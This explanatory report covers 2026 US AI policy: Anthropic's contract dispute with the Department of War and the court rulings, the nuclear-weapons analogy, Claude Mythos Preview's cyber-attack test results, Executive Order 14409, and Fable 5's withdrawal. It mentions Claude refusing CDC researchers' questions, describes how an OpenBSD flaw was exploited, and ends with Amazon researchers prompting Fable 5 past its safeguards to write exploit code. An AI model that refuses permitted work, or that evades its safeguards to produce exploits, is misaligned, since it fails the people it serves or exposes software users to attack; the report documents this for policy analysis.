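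Some members of Congress who wanted to override state laws were also prepared to regulate the largest developers. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a three-year ban on states regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, large developers would undergo independent audits every six months and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These requirements would be stricter than those in any of the three states' laws.

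After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting a later version of the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

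## The nuclear comparison and Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Within six weeks President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of War, his administration's name for the Department of Defense, had called the company a security risk. Some commentators connected the dispute to Amodei's comparison, arguing that if AI matters as much as nuclear weapons, no government will let a private company decide how its military may use it.

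### The chip sales

When Amodei made the comparison, the government was already moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China despite his warnings. He told Bloomberg that this would be a big mistake, in an interview quoted by the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Officials had probably heard the case before, because Anthropic has campaigned for years for limits on chip exports. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a column hostile to the company, reports that Amodei has lobbied the Commerce Department and testified to Congress on the subject.

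Thompson thinks the nuclear comparison can support selling chips to China instead of restricting exports. China depends on chips made in Taiwan, which gives it a reason to leave the island's factories alone. If the United States cuts China off, and AI is as decisive as nuclear weapons, China could gain by destroying the factories so that nobody has advanced AI. Thompson admits that selling the chips would also help China build autonomous weapons sooner.

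### The contract dispute

When the dispute began, American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

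In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It objected to surveillance partly because the law lets agencies buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On autonomous weapons, it argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. It did not oppose such weapons in principle, and it offered to work with the Department on making them more reliable.

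On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the Department's AI contracts. Relations then worsened because of an argument about the 3 January operation in which American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Soon after the operation, an Anthropic official discussed it with an executive at Palantir, a defence software company that supplies Claude to the government. The executive thought Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied objecting, and Amodei told the Department that his company had no problem with its tools being used in the operation.

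Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it. Either threat would hurt the company, so both could still work in bargaining, but it is hard to see how an official could sincerely believe both claims about Claude.

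Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

That evening OpenAI said it had agreed to let the Department use its models in classified settings, where until recently only Anthropic's had been available. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion is weak evidence about how good the protections were.

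Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Its reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The morning after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

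### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
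| What the judges thought caused the designation | Anthropic's public criticism of the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Position in late November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had no way to access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, in violation of the First Amendment. She also said the Department was free to choose another supplier instead of buying Claude.

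The D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite result without calling Anthropic a saboteur. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. They held that the 2018 law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives. Anthropic might be unable to change a deployed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

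The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had given the same incident little weight. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and had worked with Anthropic to fix the problem.

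Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered intentionally deceptive acts and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has overturned pro-government rulings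 in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak support for a forecast without knowing how many similar rulings the court left alone.

Anthropic has kept its terms, and the Department still objects to them. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that weapons makers have little use for a supplier whose product they can't use to make weapons. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but the restrictions he described are broader than the two uses at the centre of the dispute.

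### Thompson's argument from power

Thompson published his essay just after Hegseth's announcement. He took Amodei's comparison literally and asked what a state would do if a private company owned something as important as nuclear weapons. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Law depends on someone with the power to enforce it. Nobody can enforce international law against the strongest states, so in practice those states decide what it means.
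2. Nuclear weapons change who has that power. The United States could bomb Iran, which had none, but military action against North Korea would be far more complicated.
3. Amodei says that AI has comparable importance. If he is right, a company that controls the best AI is building a base of power that could rival the American military.
4. A state will not tolerate an independent power of that kind, especially one that tries to set terms for its armed forces.
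5. Anthropic must therefore accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president. Otherwise the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson presented this mainly as a prediction. He wrote that he did not want the government to destroy Anthropic, and he called Hegseth's designation an extreme measure. But he said he would rather the American government have the power than Amodei, whose judgement on national security he does not trust. He acknowledged that current models are "obviously not yet so powerful" that they rival the military, so his argument is about future models.

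It is too early to test the prediction fully, but events since March do not fit the choice he described. Anthropic has kept its two restrictions, and Amodei still ran the company when it went public in November at a valuation of well over $1 trillion. Hegseth's wider ban could have badly damaged Anthropic, which depends on cloud companies that also have military contracts. But Lin blocked the ban on 26 March, a month after Hegseth announced it. The government may try harder once AI is more powerful, but if the prediction is about that later period, no one can check it unless it specifies a date or a level of capability.

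### The bomb company and democratic control

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, presents the same idea as a thought experiment. In 1945 a private company called McBombalds, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, builds the first atomic bombs. President Truman wants to buy two of them to end the war with Japan. The company agrees to a demonstration in an uninhabited place but refuses to let him bomb cities. It will ship him a bomb only with a kill switch that disarms the weapon near a population centre, and it keeps its own arsenal without that restriction.

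Most people would probably be uneasy about letting McBombalds decide. Torenberg argues that somebody will control a technology this powerful, so anyone who objects to government control must explain why another party deserves it more. He does not claim that governments always use weapons well, or that the right answer in the story is obvious.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, made a more direct case for government control in a post that Thompson quoted. He asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He also argued that Anthropic's terms were less simple than they sounded, because people can disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, or whether a ship stationed off a hostile coast is acting defensively. Whoever interprets the terms gains some influence over military operations.

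Luckey's second point is the best argument for the Pentagon's position. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its restrictions. If so, Anthropic might have had to decide during a battle whether to grant one, and a commander could reasonably refuse to depend on that. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions. The Department would also have been the one seeking the exception.

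### Where the comparison fails

The McBombalds story differs from the real dispute in important ways. McBombalds has a monopoly, while Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. McBombalds also objects on moral grounds to the use of a bomb that works, whereas Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not good enough at the job.

Torenberg's story also includes a kill switch, but Anthropic cannot disable a deployed model. The story would be closer to the D.C. Circuit's reasoning if the company instead designed each new bomb to refuse certain targets. Truman could still test each new bomb before buying it. Similarly, the Department and its cloud providers already test every new Claude model before they approve it, according to Lin.

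Amodei's own comparison does not commit him to Thompson's conclusion either. He was arguing that hostile states must not get advanced AI, and a person can believe that without thinking Claude already rivals an army. Still, Thompson has identified a real difficulty for him. If Amodei wants officials to treat chips as a matter of national survival, he should expect them to take a close interest in his models too. That supports scrutiny of Anthropic, but punishing the company requires a further argument.

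Thompson's first premise is about relations between states, which have no higher authority above them, but an American company and its government are both subject to the courts. Lin's injunction stopped Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, and the government did not ask for an emergency stay. The D.C. Circuit then let the narrower exclusion stand. The courts have limited what the government can do to Anthropic, though the final limits depend on the appeals.

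Luckey also has to account for those laws in his argument about democracy, because an elected Congress wrote them. Anthropic offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier, which the military could have used for anything the law allowed. A company does not gain control of the army by declining to sell it something. Luckey's worry would be much stronger if every capable supplier refused the same uses.

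The government's treatment of Anthropic's rivals may be the strongest evidence against the nuclear explanation. If the government feared private control of a technology like the bomb, it should have worried about every leading AI company, but it signed an agreement with OpenAI on the day it banned Anthropic. Thompson could answer that OpenAI had accepted the subordinate position he described, but a government that feared the technology itself would want more than a contract, because OpenAI still owned its models and could change its mind later.

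Some former officials have argued that the penalty would be wrong even if the danger were real. In an October brief reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 of them said that no company could promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation. They also said the Pentagon announced its decision first and gave its reasons afterwards. The signatories served under presidents of both parties, though the best known, including Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, are Democrats.

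The argument about incentives is persuasive. A developer that believes its model is unreliable should say so, and the designation discourages that. The Department's best reply is that it needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work, so it should avoid suppliers whose restrictions it cannot accept, but it could have done that by ending Anthropic's contract.

### What the nuclear precedent shows

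Torenberg observes that people take government control of nuclear weapons for granted. He suggests this is partly because a government agency built the first ones, but calls that a "circumstantial point" and thinks state control became inevitable once the technology existed. The circumstance deserves more weight, because the American government started the Manhattan Project, paid for it and owned what it produced. Private firms such as DuPont built and ran some of the plants, but only as contractors. Truman never had to take the bomb from anyone, so the history does not show how a democracy treats a company that builds such a weapon with its own money.

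Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The law created a civilian commission and gave the government ownership of the material used to make nuclear bombs. The bombings had already shown what the weapon could do, while the stated risks of AI are still mostly forecasts and test results. Equally strict controls on AI would be harder to justify with that evidence.

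The 1946 Act is also a poor precedent for Hegseth's designation, because it was a public law that applied to everyone, whereas the designation was one official's decision about one supplier. In 1954 Congress loosened the state's nuclear monopoly to let private companies own reactors under licence. AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology did, so reactor licensing may be a better model for it than the state's monopoly on bombs.

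A supporter of nationalisation could accept all this and still argue that the government should take over AI laboratories before a disaster, because it had no chance to prepare in 1945. Public ownership would make the people in charge answerable to voters, at least indirectly, and would end disputes over terms of service.

Government ownership of the best models would not address Anthropic's worry about surveillance, however. If the law allows agencies to assemble detailed files on Americans, ownership would make that easier and remove a supplier that might refuse. Thompson shares some of this worry and thinks the answer is new laws and stronger oversight, which Congress could adopt whether or not the state owned any laboratory.

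The government's actions in 2026 were not steps towards owning Anthropic. The Defense Production Act threat came closest, since it would have compelled the company to supply its product. The designation instead kept Claude out of the military's own systems. A government that thought Anthropic had something comparable to a nuclear weapon would be unlikely to give up access to it, and officials were unwilling to give up Claude completely. The military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, and in April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

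### Whether the comparison influenced the government

The Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions in autumn 2025, and Hegseth made "any lawful use" the standard term on 9 January, before the Davos meeting opened. Amodei's remark at Davos therefore could not have started the dispute. The designation that resulted from the dispute came after the remark, however, so the remark might have affected how harshly the government ended it.

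Officials did not mention nuclear weapons in the reasons quoted in Lin's order. Trump accused a "woke" company of trying to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of arrogance and of seeking a veto over military operations. He came closest to addressing the company's warnings when he attacked the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a charitable movement that has paid much attention to the risk of an AI catastrophe. In his memorandum, Michael cited Amodei's public statements as a reason for distrust, but his complaint was that Anthropic had taken the contract dispute to the press. The government's record also includes a long essay that Amodei published in January. Lin discussed its passages on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

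Officials may still have made the nuclear comparison in private or elsewhere, but the people who clearly used it against Anthropic were commentators such as Thompson, Torenberg and Wilcox. The closest argument in the litigation came from a think tank aligned with Trump, which cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI in a brief (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The think tank filed the brief eight months after the designation, so it can't have been a cause of the designation.

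Neither court attributed the designation to warnings of catastrophe. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit's majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and specifically rejected a link to the company's support for AI regulation. Those explanations conflict, but either would account for action against the company that had refused the government's terms and argued about them publicly. If the government had been acting out of fear of nuclear-scale technology in private hands, it would be expected to act against several companies.

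Altman had also made nuclear comparisons, yet his company received a classified contract on the day that Anthropic lost its government business. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons was therefore not enough to make the government treat a company as a threat.

The warnings might have contributed indirectly by convincing officials that Claude was too important to accept with restrictions. Hegseth's praise shows that he valued it highly. But the agencies had been using Claude for about two years and, according to Anthropic, had given only positive feedback, so they did not need Amodei's warnings to know it was powerful. The nuclear comparison has probably influenced the debate about whether the designation was justified more than it influenced Hegseth's decision to make it.

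## Claude Mythos Preview and the executive order of June 2026

Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Part of its warning was already public because the company had accidentally exposed a draft blog post. In the draft, Anthropic predicted a wave of models that could exploit software flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. The order was a partial change of direction, since he had revoked Biden's compulsory reporting rules on his first day back in office.

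### What Anthropic claimed

A successful attack needs a flaw and a working way to take advantage of it, called an exploit. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both finding flaws and writing exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit zero-day flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to.

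They put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those it had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of the stretches that the receiving computer has not yet acknowledged. An attacker could send a position in the data so far from the real ones that the 32-bit subtraction OpenBSD uses to compare positions overflowed. The position then passed two checks that should have excluded each other, and OpenBSD deleted the only entry in its list, tried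 to add a new entry after it, and crashed. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.

The clearest evidence of improvement came from tests on Firefox. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning. This claim is the most relevant to uplift, but it is an anecdote and has no comparison group, unlike the biology trials.

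Outsiders could not check most of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of the withheld documents. These will let it prove later that it had the documents at the time, but not that the flaws were serious. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic used this to estimate that it had thousands of serious flaws still to report. But it was sending the most severe-looking flaws to the experts first, so the model's ratings of the rest may be less accurate.

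### Who got access

Anthropic expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools had done, but it withheld the model because attackers might benefit first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

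On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and the main difficulty had become verifying, reporting and repairing them. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and some were already overwhelmed. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool built into every Mac, refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 to recover.

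Anthropic also forecast that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. If so, Project Glasswing could give defenders some time but not stop the capability from spreading.

The company said in April that it needed better safeguards before it could offer such models widely. On 2 June it said that, as far as it knew, no developer had strong enough safeguards. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it evidently considered good enough. Outsiders would therefore have had trouble predicting when it would lift the precaution. By October it was replacing the original arrangement with three levels of access for approved security professionals and moving the Glasswing partners into one of them.

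### Attacks on a simulated network

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested the model on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which each test a single hacking skill.

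In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This difference is weak evidence, because two equally good models would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed to complete, so it was probably better.

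The tests show that these models can carry out a long attack without human help on a small, weakly protected network. The institute started the models inside the network, no one defended it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Most companies with critical infrastructure presumably have better defences than the simulated network, but Anthropic was also worried about hospitals, schools and others that may not.

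OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5 complicates Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 did about as well as the version of Mythos Preview that the institute had tested first. The institute attributed the abilities to general progress in programming and autonomy, not special training, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5's result supports Anthropic's forecast that competitors would soon catch up, but it also makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional.

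### Whether cheaper models could do the same

Many sceptics cited a test by AISLE, a start-up that sells its own AI system for finding software flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving eight small, cheap models code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw.

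AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, which is a large part of the work, and its OpenBSD prompt hinted at the kind of error to look for. Finding a flaw is also less useful if a model reports flaws in safe code too. When Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, only one classified it as safe every time. He acknowledged that his experiments did not show that cheap models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

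AISLE then tried to answer the objection about selecting the code. Its *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner running cheap models repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review of the sceptics' arguments by a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to test them), AISLE did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw that way. The review also describes a less favourable experiment in which Semgrep, another security company, gave older models the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. It seems that cheap models can find the easier FreeBSD flaw if people build a good system around them, but nobody has shown the same for the harder OpenBSD one.

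When someone scanned curl with Mythos Preview in May 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, expected a long list of flaws. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports only one, which was minor. Stenberg called the publicity around the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had already scanned it. In October Stenberg (2026) announced repairs for 22 more flaws, one of them the most serious kind found in curl since 2023. Unless all of these were in new code, the May scan missed some. By contrast, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of them.

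Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure how well models write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The gap was widest on a test of 41 known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview used 16 to 18 of them to take full control, and GPT-5.5 used one or two.

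Epoch AI was less sure how much Claude Mythos Preview had helped in finding flaws. It counted serious flaws reported at 21 large organisations and found 262% more in May than the 2025 baseline. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, partly with Anthropic's credits, so an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

Anthropic's claim about exploits is therefore well supported, but it is harder to tell how much of Mythos Preview's success at finding flaws came from the money and effort spent. If cheap models can also find serious flaws, as the sceptics argue, attackers already have part of what they need, and withholding one expensive model protects people less than Anthropic hoped.

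### A cancelled signing

Officials took the April announcement seriously. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then became unusually influential in White House AI policy, and was reportedly among the officials who wanted the government to act. Some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. In May the administration announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to PPC Land. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, which gave no source, officials also resented not being consulted while companies were developing the models. Anthropic said it had been discussing Mythos Preview with US officials.

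The White House drafted an executive order that would let developers give the government a model for up to 90 days before wider release. On 20 May it invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing the next day. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

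David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had called Trump that morning. He reportedly argued that voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American companies and let China get ahead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). All three had an interest in the outcome, since Musk and Zuckerberg were developing advanced models and Sacks invests in technology. OpenAI, which also sells such models, supported the order, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*.

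An unnamed source told Axios, in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), that the order was "just something doomers wanted" and that Trump "just hates regulation". For some people around the president, the link to warnings of catastrophe was a reason to reject the order. Other supporters wanted stricter rules than any in the draft. Days earlier, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 allies had asked him to make testing compulsory.

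One practical problem with the 90-day period was the number of models government testers would have to examine at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have about six models to examine at any time with 90-day reviews, compared with about two with 30-day reviews.

### What the order contains

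Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, without a public ceremony. The order was nearly identical to the leaked draft but changed the maximum review period to 30 days. Sacks dropped his opposition after that change, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

Most of the order concerns the government's own defences. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair. Section 3 deals with AI developers, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its three parts:

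- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattack. The NSA's director decides which are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- The same agencies must design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.
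- Nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models.

The 30 days come before release to selected partners, not necessarily before public release. Section 3 therefore assumes a staged release, much like Project Glasswing. The government gets access first and has a say in who gets it next. This gives officials some influence over which companies can protect themselves early, and a company left out would find it difficult to challenge the decision because the measurements are classified.

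The third part prevents officials from using Section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not stop them from restricting a model under another law.

People disagreed about how voluntary the arrangement would be. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expected the leading American developers to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules later. If he is right, the framework will cover the companies that already test their models but not those that do not, including Chinese developers.

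### Carrying out the order, and Europe's response

The agencies had until 2 July to set up the clearinghouse and until 1 August to design the testing process and the voluntary framework. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the testing, because the measurements are classified and the order does not require anyone to publish which models the government has examined.

The Brennan Center doubted the agencies could do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the 30 days end before the testers finish, or if the developer refuses a change they want, though on paper the developer can go ahead with the release.

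European governments also sought access. Britain's institute had tested Mythos Preview before its release, and mainly advised companies to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. The European Commission obtained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, and on 1 June it reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. PPC Land, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed permission from the US government, which generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Mythos was "not one off" and that more such models were coming.

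Both responses were at the voluntary end of the scale. The Commission needed American permission, which shows that the US government was treating the model as a strategic asset before it imposed any formal export control.

### What moved the officials

The order came soon after a specific warning, Anthropic's announcement, and a draft existed within about six weeks. But the White House's AI plan of July 2025 had already proposed that the government evaluate models in partnership with developers, so that part of the policy cannot have come from the announcement.

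The order does not cite Anthropic, Mythos Preview or any company's warning. It refers only to "new national security considerations" from advanced AI. The claim that Mythos Preview helped prompt the order comes mainly from journalists and analysts, including Fortune, Ferren and the Brennan Center, which called the model's release "part of the motivation". Their account fits the content of the order, since Section 3 measures only cyber capabilities, while Biden's order also covered biological weapons and loss of control. If general warnings of catastrophe had prompted the new order, it would probably have included those dangers too.

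That makes the demonstrated capability a better explanation than the companies' broader rhetoric. Its effect is much harder to separate from that of Anthropic's April warning, which was largely a report on the capability. GPT-5.5 would have been a useful comparison, since OpenAI did not hold it back in the same way, but officials were already alarmed when it came out. Withholding Mythos Preview probably added to the alarm, because it showed that Anthropic would limit its own sales and brought in large companies that could tell officials what the model had found in their software.

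Officials may also have acted out of fear of blame. After a serious attack on hospitals or banks, voters would ask why the government had ignored a public warning, and the order specifically mentions rural hospitals and community banks. But the evidence for this motive is only circumstantial, and officials who mainly wanted to avoid blame might not have wanted early access, because the government would share responsibility if an attacker used a model that the NSA had already examined for 30 days.

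In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards against biological weapons because they could not rule out the danger, but neither precaution led to an order like this one. Neither case had produced a result as easy to understand as a flaw that had survived 27 years of expert review. Mythos Preview most likely gave officials who already wanted some form of testing a concrete reason to press for it.

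The simplest explanation for why the order was voluntary is that the president did not want to regulate AI companies, and that officials such as Bessent asked for as much as they thought he would sign. The lobbying does not explain it, because the May draft was already voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing, as Lennett noted. Sacks and the executives did delay the order and probably shortened the review period. A lack of legal power was not the whole reason either. A full licensing system would probably need a new law, but Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make reporting compulsory, and Trump could have tried the same.

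Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that, without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach. Trump signed the order a week later, but the process was not yet in place when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models on 12 June.

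## The export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Claude Fable 5 was available to customers for about three days in June 2026 before Anthropic switched it off in response to a government order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) described this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Anthropic, which had spent two months describing the dangers of its Mythos models, argued that the danger at issue was small. The administration argued that it was large enough to require a licence, although it had disclaimed licensing ten days earlier.

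### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Amazon, which belongs to Glasswing and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

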